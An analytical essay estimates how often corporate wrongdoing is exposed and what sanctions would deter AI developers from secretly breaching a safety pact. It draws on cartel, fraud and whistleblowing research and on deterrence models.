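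In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow examined more than 500 cartels that the US Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. The cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, presumably because their members then cared more about quick profits than about preserving the agreement. A stronger amnesty policy for members who confessed had no significant effect on break-ups. If impatience ends many cartels, the yearly chance of being caught could be well below 13%.

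*A tip of the iceberg?* (Ormosi 2011), the working paper for a 2014 journal article of the same name, uses a technique from ecology. A biologist can estimate how many fish live in a pond by catching 50, marking them, putting them back and later catching another batch. If a quarter of the new batch carry marks, the pond holds about 200 fish. Ormosi treated companies as the fish and each European Commission cartel investigation as a catch. His data covered 492 companies in 110 cases between 1984 and 2005, and 94 of the companies had offended more than once.

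His version of the method uses the gaps between catches to estimate the chance of capture in each year, rather than the size of the population. A company that the Commission caught in 1990 and again in 1995 could probably have been caught in the years between, so those years count as misses. From many such histories, he estimated that the chance of capture was below 20% in all but three years, and often below 10%.

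This is a yearly chance, but the working paper's abstract restates it as less than a fifth of all cartels being discovered, which could easily be misread as covering a cartel's whole life. Over six years, a yearly chance of 10% adds up to a 47% chance of capture, and a yearly chance of 20% adds up to 74%. The yearly figure is also an upper limit, because it describes only companies that the Commission caught at least once, and those it never caught were presumably harder to catch.

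Davies and Ormosi estimate the hidden proportion more directly. They simulated the harm done by cartels, including those never detected, and concluded on cautious assumptions that undetected harm is at least twice as large as detected harm. At most a third of the harm from existing cartels would then be detected. This happens to match the Andersen estimate, though it comes from a simulation and measures harm rather than the number of cases.

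The research on cartels gives no reason to think secret corporate misconduct is much easier to expose than the Andersen study implies. It includes no separate figure for employees.

### How long exposed wrongdoing had run

Estimates of the delay before exposure vary widely with the kind of wrongdoing. Harrington and Wei report that in most studies, exposed cartels lasted five to seven years on average. Dyck and colleagues list 241 securities frauds that spanned 464 company-years, or just under two years each. The 122 cases behind the SEC actions averaged about three years. These averages are rough, since they cover only years within the study period and use dates set after the exposure.

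Theft from employers usually comes out sooner. In ACFE's 2026 survey of fraud examiners, the median case had lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, Accounting Today reported. The median was the same in 2024. One third of the cases in the 2026 survey had lasted less than six months, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. Those cases had a median loss of $40,000, compared with $1.12 million for cases that lasted more than five years.

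Reporting channels may help expose wrongdoing sooner. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022*, the median fraud lasted 12 months at organisations with a hotline and 18 months at those without. Organisations with hotlines probably have better controls overall, so the hotline may explain only part of the difference. Even 12 months is three times as long as the four-month training run in the opening example.

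ACFE measures the time until the organisation itself learns of the fraud. The delay that matters for a safety pact is the time until the other parties know, which can only be longer.

### Why exposed cases mislead

The median of 12 months covers only frauds that examiners investigated, so it doesn't mean that half of all frauds come to light within a year. If a third of frauds ever come to light, for example, and half of those do so within 12 months, then only a sixth of all frauds are exposed within a year. Another sixth are exposed later, and the remaining two thirds are never exposed.

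Exposed cases may also mislead us about how long wrongdoing lasts. Harrington and Wei found that the direction of the error depends on how cartels differ from one another. If all cartels faced the same chances of collapse and discovery, the exposed ones would be a fair sample, and their average duration would match that of all cartels.

Real cartels differ in how easy they are to discover. One that involves many people and sells to alert industrial customers tends to come to light early and appear in the data, while a small, careful one may last for decades without ever entering a researcher's sample. This difference makes exposed cartels look shorter-lived than cartels in general. But some unstable cartels fall apart within months, before anyone notices them, and their absence from the data makes exposed cartels look longer-lived.

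The resulting error was below 20% in most of Harrington and Wei's calculations, but it reached 34% when cartels differed greatly in how likely they were to collapse. After allowing for this error, they estimated that a cartel has a 17% chance each year of collapsing, being discovered or both. Official durations also tend to be too short, because investigators usually date a cartel from the earliest evidence they have, or from a date they negotiated with the defendants, and the real start may be earlier.

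The same reasoning applies to fraud. If a fraud is equally likely to end in every month that it runs, a median duration of 12 months corresponds to a rate of about 0.69 a year. At that rate, 29% of cases would last less than six months, close to the one third in the survey. But the rate includes frauds that end without anyone discovering them, so the rate of exposure alone must be lower, perhaps much lower. Treating 29% as the chance that a new fraud comes to light within six months would repeat the mistake that writers made about cartels.

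### An illustrative exposure rate

None of these studies measures how quickly hidden wrongdoing comes to light from the moment it begins. The Andersen study allows a rough calculation, which is an illustration and not a finding of its authors. Their window lasted 25 months, and about a third of the frauds already under way at ordinary companies came out during it. If the exposure rate h was constant, then

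1 − e^(−h × 25/12) = 0.33,

which gives h ≈ 0.19 a year for all detectors together. Employees account for one eighth of exposures, so their rate is about 0.024 a year. The table shows the chance of exposure within various periods. The last column is one eighth of the middle one.

| Time since the wrongdoing began | Anyone exposes it | An employee exposes it first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% | 0.6% |
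| 6 months | 9% | 1% |
| 1 year | 17% | 2% |
| 25 months | 33% | 4% |

Varying the detection probability within its confidence interval gives a six-month figure of 6% to 13% for all detectors and 0.8% to 1.7% for employees.

This reading of the Andersen study leans toward a high estimate of exposure. Dyck and colleagues treat one third as the proportion of frauds that ever come to light, and so does the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. Their comparison covers only frauds that came out within 25 months, and some of the rest may have surfaced later. If the rest do stay hidden for good, and frauds last two to three years on average, the chance of exposure within six months falls to between 5% and 8%.

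The constant rate is a simplifying assumption. A fraud may be least likely to be exposed in its first weeks, when few people know about it and no auditor has yet examined the accounts. Or exposure may be most likely then, if a new participant is shocked enough to object. The frauds in the Andersen study were already running when the window opened, so they can't show which is true.

It is an even bigger assumption that employees' share of exposures stays the same as a fraud ages. Analysts and auditors often need published accounts, while an employee may know on the first day. If employees were responsible for half of all exposures in the first six months, the chance of an employee exposing a fraud in that time would be between 4% and 5%, four times the figure in the table. But an employee may also spend months making sure, collecting documents or trying internal channels first. The available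 studies do not break down exposures by both the age of the fraud and who revealed it.

The formula is also unsuitable for very long periods because it implies that every secret eventually comes out, whereas wrongdoing ends, witnesses move on and documents disappear. For wrongdoing that needs only a few months to achieve its aim, the more important uncertainty is how quickly the people who know about it decide to speak.

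## Why employees who know speak or stay silent

About two thirds of American employees who see misconduct at work say they report it. Yet by the estimate above, employees are the first to expose only about 4% of corporate frauds. Both figures could be right, since telling a manager about a colleague's expenses is a much smaller step than revealing something the whole company is hiding.

Before anyone acts on corporate wrongdoing, an employee has to see it, recognise it as wrong and report it. Whoever receives the report has to believe it, and it has to reach a person able and willing to act. If each of these five steps succeeded 60% of the time (an invented figure), wrongdoing would lead to action about 8% of the time. The last step is harder when senior managers approved the conduct, because the people willing to act are then mostly outside the company.

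### Seeing, recognising and reporting

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US nonprofit, has surveyed employees about misconduct since 1994. ECI's newest US figures, in *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024), come from 2,845 employees of for-profit companies surveyed between August 2022 and January 2023. Of these, 46% had observed misconduct. Among those who had, 64% reported it, and 49% of those who reported it believed they had suffered retaliation.

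29% of remote employees had observed misconduct, compared with 50% of those on site. ECI suggests that distance from colleagues may explain some of this difference. A company that wanted to hide wrongdoing could deliberately create the same distance by splitting up the work.

The proportion of employees who say they have seen misconduct also depends on the survey's questions. ECI's *2023 Global Business Ethics Survey Report* (2023) gives a median of 65% across 42 countries. But the Institute of Business Ethics and the Compliance Institute found that only 25% of 12,000 employees in 16 countries had been aware of misconduct or illegal activity in the past year, according to The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024). Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026) gives 22%, from a US poll for the employment law firm.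 ECI combines answers about 26 specific kinds of misconduct, and the list probably reminds people of offences they would otherwise have forgotten or thought too minor to mention. Its US list includes breaches of internet policy and favouritism in hiring, so the 46% is a poor guide to how many employees have seen something serious.

Witnesses may also fail to recognise what they see as wrong. In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School (2018) described a question he asked large US companies anonymously while testing their hotlines. He asked whether a school could use the company car park when a city councillor's child attended the school and the councillor might later influence planning decisions that affected the company. Most companies wanted more details first, but 46 gave a direct answer, and they split almost evenly between yes and no. One company that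 refused thought the favour could count as an improper payment, while one that agreed praised it as good citizenship. Engineers may disagree in the same way about a borderline training run.

ECI's 64% reporting rate was down from 75% in 2017, and reporting had fallen for all 21 kinds of misconduct in the US survey. The rate fell by 35% for falsified financial information and by 39% for lying to customers, suppliers or the public. But the overall rate had also been 64% in 2013, so the figures do not show a long decline.

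Other surveys suggest that even 64% is too high. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which covers 1.2 million responses from 98 companies, found that half of the employees who witnessed misconduct did not report it. The accounting firm EY cites Ethisphere's 2024 edition, in which 93% of employees said they would be willing to report misconduct, but only 50% of those who had observed it had done so. Employees' stated willingness to report is therefore weak evidence that they would.

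People near the top may be even more likely to stay silent. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 43% of board members said they had kept a concern about misconduct to themselves in the past two years, compared with 19% of employees. This may simply be because board members come across more causes for concern. But they are also the most likely to know about a decision the company is hiding from its staff.

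Fear of retaliation is one reason employees stay silent. Most of the retaliation ECI's respondents described was social. About a quarter said colleagues had ignored them, and similar proportions said a supervisor had ignored them or given them worse assignments. ECI surveyed only people who had jobs at the time, so it must have missed some of those who had lost theirs and not found another. Its earlier research found that most retaliation happens within three weeks of an employee's report, whereas whistleblowers who hope for a reward under the False Claims Act may wait years for it.

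### What happens to a report

Even when an employee decides to speak, the company's hotline may not work. Soltes drew a random sample of 250 large US listed companies and tried every telephone and web hotline he could access. One fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected number or a link to the wrong page. One company's "anonymous" email line accepted messages only from employees' work accounts. He could not test the hotlines of 19 companies, some of which showed the contact details only to staff who had logged in, so he considers one fifth a conservative estimate.

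The companies' policies also discouraged some callers. In 13% of the sample, the code of conduct urged people to give their names or warned that anonymous reports might be hard to investigate. Companies with more regulatory violations in the previous three years were more likely to include such language. They may have wanted to investigate problems faster, but employees with something serious to report had less reason to trust the hotline.

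Soltes then used each company's web form or email address to send it four questions, about a possible bribe, delayed invoices, harassment and discrimination, and gave it two weeks to reply. More than 90% of companies did. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), the published version of the study, likewise reports that about 10% failed to respond in time. The response rate is higher than critics of hotlines might expect, but it measures only whether somebody answered. For legal reasons, Soltes asked about things that might happen rather than things that had happened, and he did not answer the companies' follow-up questions.

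A company can answer a report politely and still do nothing about it. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, who wrote that more than seven hotline calls over two years had pointed to a theft before anyone investigated properly. The delay cost the company over $100,000, while acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. ADT had a strong reason to stop the theft because it was the victim.

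The largest study of internal reports, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), gives a more favourable picture. It analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. According to the summary in U4's *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*, companies that received more reports faced fewer and smaller lawsuits and government fines. An earlier article about the research, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018), argues that many reports are a sign of managers trying to deal with problems early, and not necessarily of more problems.

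That may be right, although well-run companies could both attract more reports and break fewer rules without one causing the other. Not every company wants the reports. According to an article about the research on the website of NAVEX (2018), the hotline provider that supplied the data, many executive teams had told compliance officers their goal was to receive no reports.

A good internal hotline can help or hurt a party to a safety pact. If a team has broken the pact without its managers' knowledge, an internal report could end the breach within days. But if the managers ordered the breach, they learn from the hotline who objects, and an employee who might have gone to a newspaper may spend months waiting for an internal answer.

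Employees whose complaints end up in court describe much worse treatment than Soltes received. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined whistleblower lawsuits filed under the False Claims Act. The employees said that their companies had ignored the problem in most cases, tried to cover it up in 10% and opened an internal investigation in only 6%. Employees whose companies fixed the problem had much less reason to sue, so the 6% figure understates how often companies in general investigate. It may be about right for companies that profit from the wrongdoing.

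An employee's last resort is to report to someone outside the company. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, write that employees often do not know about regulators' whistleblowing programmes, or doubt that a regulator would investigate their tip. An engineer who wants to report a breach of a voluntary pact may not even have an agency responsible for receiving the report.

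### Cheaper dismissals and larger rewards

Surveys can show that frightened employees keep quiet, but not how many would speak if they had less to fear. Comparing companies doesn't isolate the effect of fear either, because those that treat whistleblowers well differ from the rest in many other ways. A better test would examine what happens when the risks of speaking change but the wrongdoing does not.

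Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied whether unemployment benefits affect how often employees report their employers. Higher benefits reduce the harm of being fired for reporting. After large increases in benefits, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, which also recorded more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, judging by their poor employee relations, weak internal controls and weak monitoring. This pattern is consistent with fear of dismissal having kept employees quiet.

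An earlier version of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law which completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. No such law exists, so this figure extrapolates well beyond the changes the researchers could observe. The paper also rules out that higher benefits had made workplaces more dangerous.

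Even if the estimate is right, full protection would not greatly raise the chance of exposure. If employees expose four in 100 corporate frauds, a 36.9% increase would bring that to five or six. The effect might be larger or smaller for corporate secrets than for safety complaints. A worker who complains about an unguarded machine is often protecting himself, can point to the machine, and has a regulator whose job is to inspect it.

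Dey and colleagues tested the effect of money. In the US, trial courts must follow the rulings of the appeals court for their region. Three appeals-court decisions at different times made False Claims Act suits more valuable to whistleblowers, by strengthening their position in settlement talks or by raising the damages or penalties available. The researchers compared trial courts affected by each decision with unaffected ones, before and after the decision, using more than 5,000 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. Appeals courts assign judges to cases at random, so the decisions were unlikely to reflect what local whistleblowers were already doing.

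The affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits, and the Justice Department investigated the suits for 36.5% longer on average. The researchers take the longer investigations as a sign of better information, not the weak claims that critics of rewards expect, since the department can dismiss a meritless claim quickly. The share of cases that the department joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3%. The higher rewards did not make employees less likely to raise the problem inside the company before suing.

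These decisions raised an existing reward, so the 6.9% increase does not measure the effect of a government introducing a reward where there was none. The gap between healthcare and other industries in the 2010 study suggests that effect could be larger, but the study included only 17 healthcare cases. If employees expose four of every 100 frauds, a 6.9% increase would raise that to only about 4.3.

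The study also gives the best available figures on retaliation against whistleblowers and on their later careers. Whistleblowers said their companies retaliated in 79% of cases, close to the share in the much smaller 2010 sample. More than a third said they had been fired. But among 89 people whose careers the researchers could follow on a networking site, the average whistleblower found a new job in about a year, and 52% moved to one at least as good as the one they had left.

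For a larger group, Dey and colleagues compared each whistleblower with a colleague of the same sex and similar age who had held a similar position at the same company. One, five and ten years later, the whistleblowers' annual income was $5,500 to $6,500 lower, a loss of 7% to 9%. The income data appear to be medians for the neighbourhoods where people lived, so they would show little change for someone who lost half their salary but did not move. The researchers estimated the expected reward at about $140,000, enough to cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 20 years.

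On these figures, whistleblowing under the False Claims Act pays on average. But a few very large awards may raise that average, and an employee deciding whether to speak can't know whether the case will succeed. Without a reward, only the loss remains. Someone with a high salary and valuable shares would also have much more to lose than the employees in this study, for whom $140,000 was roughly three years' pay.

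### Do more witnesses mean more exposure?

A large secret project needs many people, which seems to make exposure almost certain. If each of n witnesses independently speaks with probability q, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of exposure is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each witness independently has a 1% chance of speaking out, the chance of exposure is 39% with 50 witnesses and 99% with 500. On this view, a developer should worry most about the size of the team.

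The model can also be used to work out each witness's chance of speaking from the share of frauds that employees expose. If 50 people know about a typical fraud, and employees expose 4% of such frauds, then each witness has only about a 0.08% chance of speaking. With 500 equally reluctant witnesses, the chance of exposure would be about 34%. The figure of 50 is a guess, but the comparison shows how strongly the model's result depends on the number of witnesses.

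Real witnesses are not independent, because they often share managers, lawyers and beliefs about whether the project is harmful. Suppose that in half of all companies nobody would ever speak, and in the other half each witness has a 2% chance of speaking. The average is still 1%, but the chance of exposure is now 32% with 50 witnesses and about 50% with 500, and adding more witnesses can't raise it above 50%. A company that recruits people who share its outlook can therefore keep a secret even with a large staff.

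Witnesses may also rely on one another to speak. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that exposure is worth b to every witness, whoever speaks. Anyone who speaks loses c, which is less than b, and all the witnesses decide at the same time. Each wants the secret to come out but would prefer someone else to reveal it. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke set b at one, which makes clear that only the ratio of c to b matters.

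To find how often people speak, let s be the chance that any one witness stays silent. A witness who speaks receives b − c for certain. One who stays silent receives b if at least one of the other n − 1 witnesses speaks, which is worth b(1 − s^(n−1)) on average. If speaking were the better choice, everyone would speak, and nobody would need to. If silence were better, nobody would speak, and it would be worth someone's while to do so. In a stable outcome where all witnesses behave alike, the two choices must therefore be worth the same:

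b − c = b(1 − s^(n−1)), so s = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

The chance that all n witnesses stay silent is s^n, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

The chance that nobody volunteers rises as the group grows, as *Let George Do It* also states. The table compares the two models, with the loss from speaking set at half its benefit in the volunteer's dilemma.

| Witnesses | Independent witnesses (q = 1%): chance of exposure | Volunteer's dilemma (c/b = 0.5): chance that each speaks | Volunteer's dilemma: chance of exposure |
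|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 54% |
| 50 | 39% | 1.4% | 51% |
| 500 | 99% | 0.14% | 50% |

In the volunteer's dilemma, adding witnesses lowers the chance that anyone speaks, but most of the drop comes from the first few. As the group grows, the chance settles near 1 − c/b, where c is what a witness loses by speaking and b is what exposure is worth to them. The loss from speaking therefore matters far more than the size of the group. If the loss were 96% of the value of exposure, the chance would be 8% with two witnesses and about 4% with hundreds. If the loss were greater than that value, nobody would speak.

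That makes the model very sensitive to reductions in the cost. Starting from 96%, cutting the cost by a tenth would raise the chance of exposure in a large group from 4% to almost 14%. The research on unemployment benefits suggests a milder response, since even complete protection from job loss would increase safety complaints by only an estimated 36.9%. Safety complaints are a different kind of report, but the comparison is a reason not to take the model's numbers literally.

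Diekmann's model also leaves out several things that matter in a company. Witnesses can wait, sound out colleagues and go public together, which may make speaking safer for each of them. Many do not know how many others know, and an engineer who thinks she is the only witness cannot rely on someone else to speak. Some people speak because they think it is right, whatever anyone else does. Others would lose money if the secret came out, so for them b is negative. In experiments, individuals do tend to volunteer less often in larger groups, as the model predicts. But experiments have not reliably confirmed its prediction that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer at all.

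More witnesses probably make exposure more likely, but by much less than if each decided independently whether to speak. An additional witness adds most to the chance of exposure when they are unlike the rest, such as a contractor or someone who recently left, because their silence does not depend on the same manager or the same beliefs. A rival that learns 500 people work on a project should therefore not count them as 500 separate chances of a leak.

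### How fast large secrets leak

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to measure the chance that a single insider gives a secret away, in order to show that the huge conspiracies some people believe in could not stay hidden (*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, 2016). He used three real secrets that had come out: the US National Security Agency's (NSA) surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and a scandal over flawed forensic science at the FBI.

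For each secret, Grimes estimated how many people could have leaked it and how long it had lasted. If each of N people has a yearly chance p of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treated this as a constant rate, φ, so the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−φt), the formula used earlier. For the NSA he used 30,000 people and about six years. If the secret had an even chance of being exposed by then, p is about four in a million. The FBI case, with about 500 people over a similar period, gives roughly one in 4,000, which is 60 times as high.

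Using the lower rate, which favours the conspirators, Grimes still calculated that a faked Moon landing involving 411,000 people would have had a 95% chance of coming out within four years. A corporate secret involves far fewer people and may need to last only months. With 50 insiders, his lower rate gives a 0.01% chance of a leak within six months, and the FBI rate gives 0.6%. With 500 insiders, the figures are 0.1% and almost 6%. The previous section's illustrative estimate of 1% for all employees together falls within this range, but the range is too wide to lend it much support.

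The paper contained a mathematical error. Grimes had also modelled conspiracies whose members gradually die, so that the yearly risk of a leak falls, but he kept the formula for a constant risk. This can make a secret's total chance of having leaked by year 30 lower than its chance by year 20, which is impossible. Grimes corrected the equation in *Correction* (2016), replacing the constant rate multiplied by time with the sum of the changing risks over the whole period:

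L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt).

The correction makes no difference when the number of people stays the same, so it does not change the short-term figures above. Some readers thought it did not go far enough. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), the economist Richard Tol pointed out that statisticians had published models of changing risks as early as 1972, and one critic called the values Grimes had put into his model "completely unsupportable".

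The choice of cases is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the rate. All three secrets came out, and Grimes had no way to include those that never did, so his estimates are probably too high for secrets in general. However, 30,000 is close to the NSA's whole workforce, and most of those people probably knew nothing about the programme. If only 3,000 had known, the rate per person would be ten times as high. Counting too many people would make the estimate too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

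## When the risk of exposure makes a breach unprofitable

A small chance of exposure can still deter a breach if the company would lose enough by being exposed. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968, gives the standard account of how large that loss must be. Its author, the economist Gary Becker, assumed that people commit offences when they expect to benefit more than they would from spending their time and money on something else.

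Let Y be the income from an offence, and let U measure how much a given income is worth to the offender. With p and S as before, the offence is worth, on average,

pU(Y − S) + (1 − p)U(Y).

The simplest case is a company that is indifferent to risk, so that a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 is exactly as bad as losing $10 for certain. For such a company the expression reduces to Y − pS. If g is the amount by which Y exceeds what the company could earn honestly, the first section's rule follows, and the sanction deters the breach when

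pS ≥ g, or S ≥ g/p.

If a third of breaches came to light, as Dyck and colleagues estimated for fraud, the sanction would have to be about three times the gain to make a breach unprofitable. If only employees exposed breaches, and they exposed four in 100, it would have to be 25 times the gain.

In this formula, p is the company's own estimate of the chance of exposure. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) note in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that offenders rarely know the true chance of detection and may take a year or more to notice that it has risen. An executive who is certain that the staff are loyal may estimate p at close to zero, even if the historical record suggests it is higher.

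For a company indifferent to risk, doubling p deters exactly as much as doubling S. Because detection costs money and fines cost very little to impose, this implies that a government should catch few offenders and punish them severely. But Becker showed that people who dislike risk respond more to a heavier sanction, while people who like it respond more to a higher chance of being caught. He also noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction matters more than the severity of the punishment, which in his theory would mean that offenders like risk. A simpler explanation for companies is that they can't lose more than they have, so raising a fine beyond that point doesn't deter them further.

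### What a company can lose

Suppose a company worth $60 million faces either a 10% chance of a $100 million fine or a 20% chance of a $50 million fine. The expected fine is $10 million in both cases, but the company can pay only $60 million of the larger one, so its expected cost in that case is $6 million. Once a fine exceeds what the company can pay, a higher chance of exposure still raises the expected cost, but a bigger fine does not.

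Polinsky and Shavell write w for the offender's wealth. Since S can't exceed w, deterrence requires p to be at least g/w, however angry the regulator is. They assume, to keep the mathematics simple, that the offender can't use the gain to pay the fine. A company often could, in which case it can lose w + g and the requirement becomes

p ≥ g/(w + g).

A company worth $50 billion that could gain $10 billion from a breach therefore needs to face at least a 17% chance of exposure for the breach to be unprofitable. If the breach would make the company ten times as valuable, g is nine times w, and the chance has to be at least 90%. A start-up that is about to run out of money has almost nothing to lose, so even a modest gain may be worth the risk. Lost customers and cancelled contracts don't raise the maximum loss, because they too can only reduce the company's value to zero.

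Actual penalties are usually well below the limit. Polinsky and Shavell cite a 1989 estimate that monetary sanctions on US corporations averaged 33% of the harm they caused, although it left out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits. Companies can also use political influence to undermine enforcement. In *Countering Capture*, Arlen (2022) argues that civil penalties are a poor substitute for criminal liability, even when the sums are identical, because the choice between them affects how easily companies can do this.

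Setting every penalty at the maximum would cause a different problem. If a training run 1% over an agreed limit brought the same penalty as one at ten times the limit, a developer that had already gone slightly over would have no reason to stop there. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offence marginal deterrence. Preserving it requires smaller penalties for small breaches than for large ones, which may lead more developers to risk small breaches.

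A limited S can deter more if it applies to the dangerous act itself, whether or not harm follows. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. If detection is certain, a $1 million fine for using the tank deters as well as a $10 million fine for a spill, and the owner is more likely to be able to pay it. An accident with a powerful AI system could cause more damage than any developer could pay for, so a sanction that applied only after an accident would be too small to deter. A smaller sanction could deter if it applied to the secret run itself.

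### Managers who gain when the company loses

The analysis so far has treated the company as the decision-maker, but its managers make the decisions, and they have their own gains and losses. Suppose, using invented figures, that a breach would earn the company $1 billion, with a 20% chance of exposure and a sanction of $10 billion. The expected sanction is $2 billion, so the company loses $1 billion on average. The executive who approves the breach expects a $5 million bonus and would lose $20 million in shares and future pay if the breach were exposed. The executive's expected loss is $4 million, so the executive gains $1 million on average. If there is also a 50% chance that the executive will have left before the exposure and lose nothing, the expected loss falls to $2 million. A larger fine on the company would not change the executive's decision unless it also changed the executive's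 pay.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) mostly assumes that managers serve shareholders, and says this is most reasonable when the owners run the company themselves. It says managers of a listed company may do wrong to save their jobs, expecting to have retired or left by the time anyone finds out. It also cites evidence that some corporate crimes are more common where pay depends on short-run profits. Companies could tie pay to long-run profits, so that whoever earned the bonus bears the cost of a later sanction, but this is difficult if staff change jobs often.

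Another remedy is to pay people more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they lose income if they are dismissed. That doesn't deter a manager who expects to keep the job only if the wrongdoing succeeds. The leaders of a developer that is falling behind its rivals could easily be in this position.

Governments can use prison to deter people who can't pay a large enough fine. Polinsky and Shavell explain that imprisoning employees may be worthwhile even when their employer could pay such a fine, because the worst an employer can usually do to its staff is cut their pay or dismiss them. Prison is rarely an option for a breach of a voluntary pact, which leaves the company's own control over its staff. As an article in ProMarket points out, corporate crime benefits employees only if the company's policies on pay, promotion and retention reward it.

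### Why a company may prefer not to look

Penalties can also discourage a company from looking for wrongdoing by its own staff. Arlen first developed this argument in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), and Arlen and Kraakman illustrate it with an example. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each offence. If the fine for each detected offence is F, the company's expected fines are 5 × 1/5 × F = F. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the records from monitoring raise the chance of detecting each offence to one half. Expected fines rise to 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F.

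Monitoring prevents two offences but leaves the company worse off, even before the cost of monitoring. Raising F makes monitoring even less attractive. This result depends on the numbers. In another version, monitoring reduces the offenders from five to two and raises the chance of detection only to one third. Expected fines then fall to two thirds of F, so the company will monitor if monitoring costs less than F/3.

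The same reasoning may explain why some executive teams, according to NAVEX, wanted to receive no reports. A developer that investigates a worried engineer's complaint creates documents that a court can demand or another employee can leak. If it doesn't investigate, the breach may stay hidden, and its leaders can truthfully say they didn't know. This applies only to breaches by staff acting without approval, because leaders who ordered a breach already know about it.

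Arlen and Kraakman propose making the penalty depend on what the company did to prevent and report wrongdoing. Suppose proper monitoring costs M, and a company that fails to monitor pays F = 2M for each detected offence. Without monitoring, its expected fines are 2M. With monitoring, it pays M and no fines, so it monitors. However, a court has to decide what proper monitoring is, and a company that satisfies the court then has little reason to care about the harm its staff still cause. Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer a mixed system with a high basic penalty and a large reduction for companies that monitor, investigate and report. In later work, Arlen favoured implementing such a system mainly through agreements in which prosecutors defer or drop charges, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Turning Corporate Criminals into Corporate Cops*.

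The parties to a pact could apply the same idea by reducing the sanction for a party that confesses its breach. Polinsky and Shavell describe an offender who faces a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine, which is an expected fine of $100. If the fine for those who confess is $99, the offender will confess, and the rule deters almost as well as it would without the discount. But the less likely exposure is, the larger the discount has to be. At a 4% chance of exposure, a party would confess only if its sanction fell below 4% of the full one.

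### Breaches that pay as long as they last

The calculations so far leave out time. Some breaches, such as skipping expensive safety tests on every model, produce a steady benefit, which we call b per year. (In this section, b, c and q no longer have the meanings they had for witnesses above.) Exposure occurs at a rate of h per year, ends the breach and costs the company S. Let r be the company's yearly discount rate, and V the value today of a breach that is still hidden.

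Over a very short time dt, the company earns b dt. There is a chance h dt that exposure comes and costs it S. Otherwise it still has a hidden breach worth V, slightly discounted because time has passed:

V = b dt − hS dt + (1 − h dt)(1 − r dt)V.

Multiplying out the brackets and dropping the negligible term in (dt)² leaves (r + h)V = b − hS, so

V = (b − hS)/(r + h).

A breach is profitable when b > hS, meaning that the yearly gain b exceeds the yearly rate of exposure h multiplied by the sanction S. This is Becker's condition with yearly rates in place of totals. At the illustrative rate of 0.19 a year calculated earlier from the Andersen study, the sanction would have to be worth at least 5.3 years of gains to make the breach unprofitable.

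The discount rate affects how much the breach is worth but not whether it is profitable, because the gains and the risk of loss accumulate over the same period. A long delay between exposure and punishment changes this. If courts take D years to impose the sanction S, it is worth only Se^(−rD) at the moment of exposure. At a discount rate of 10%, a five-year delay reduces the deterrent value of S by 39%.

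### A prize at the end

A secret training run is different because it brings no benefit until the model is ready. Suppose the developer wins the prize W at time T if nobody has exposed the breach by then. If someone exposes it before T, the developer loses the prize and also incurs the sanction. For now, assume that nobody can punish the developer after T, and ignore discounting.

The chance that the breach stays hidden until T is e^(−hT), so the expected gain is We^(−hT). The expected loss is S(1 − e^(−hT)). The sanction deters the breach when

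S(1 − e^(−hT)) ≥ We^(−hT).

Dividing both sides by e^(−hT), and then by W(e^(hT) − 1), gives

S/W ≥ 1/(e^(hT) − 1).

When hT is small, the right-hand side is close to 1/(hT), so halving the time the breach needs roughly doubles the sanction required to deter it. With an exposure rate of 0.19 a year, the sanction has to be about ten times the prize if the breach takes six months, and about 15 times if it takes four. Only the total risk over the period matters, so a high risk in the last month can make up for a low one in the first.

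Taking away the prize when a breach is exposed adds little deterrence if exposure is unlikely, because it lowers the required sanction only by the value of the prize. In the first section's example, with a $10 billion prize, the required sanction would fall from $20 billion to $10 billion at a one-in-two chance of exposure, and from $200 billion to $190 billion at one in twenty.

What happens after T matters more. Let z be the chance that a breach still hidden at T comes out later, and S₂ the sanction the developer would then suffer. It has already won the prize, and keeps it. The expected loss grows by e^(−hT)zS₂, and the same steps as before give

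S(e^(hT) − 1) + zS₂ ≥ W.

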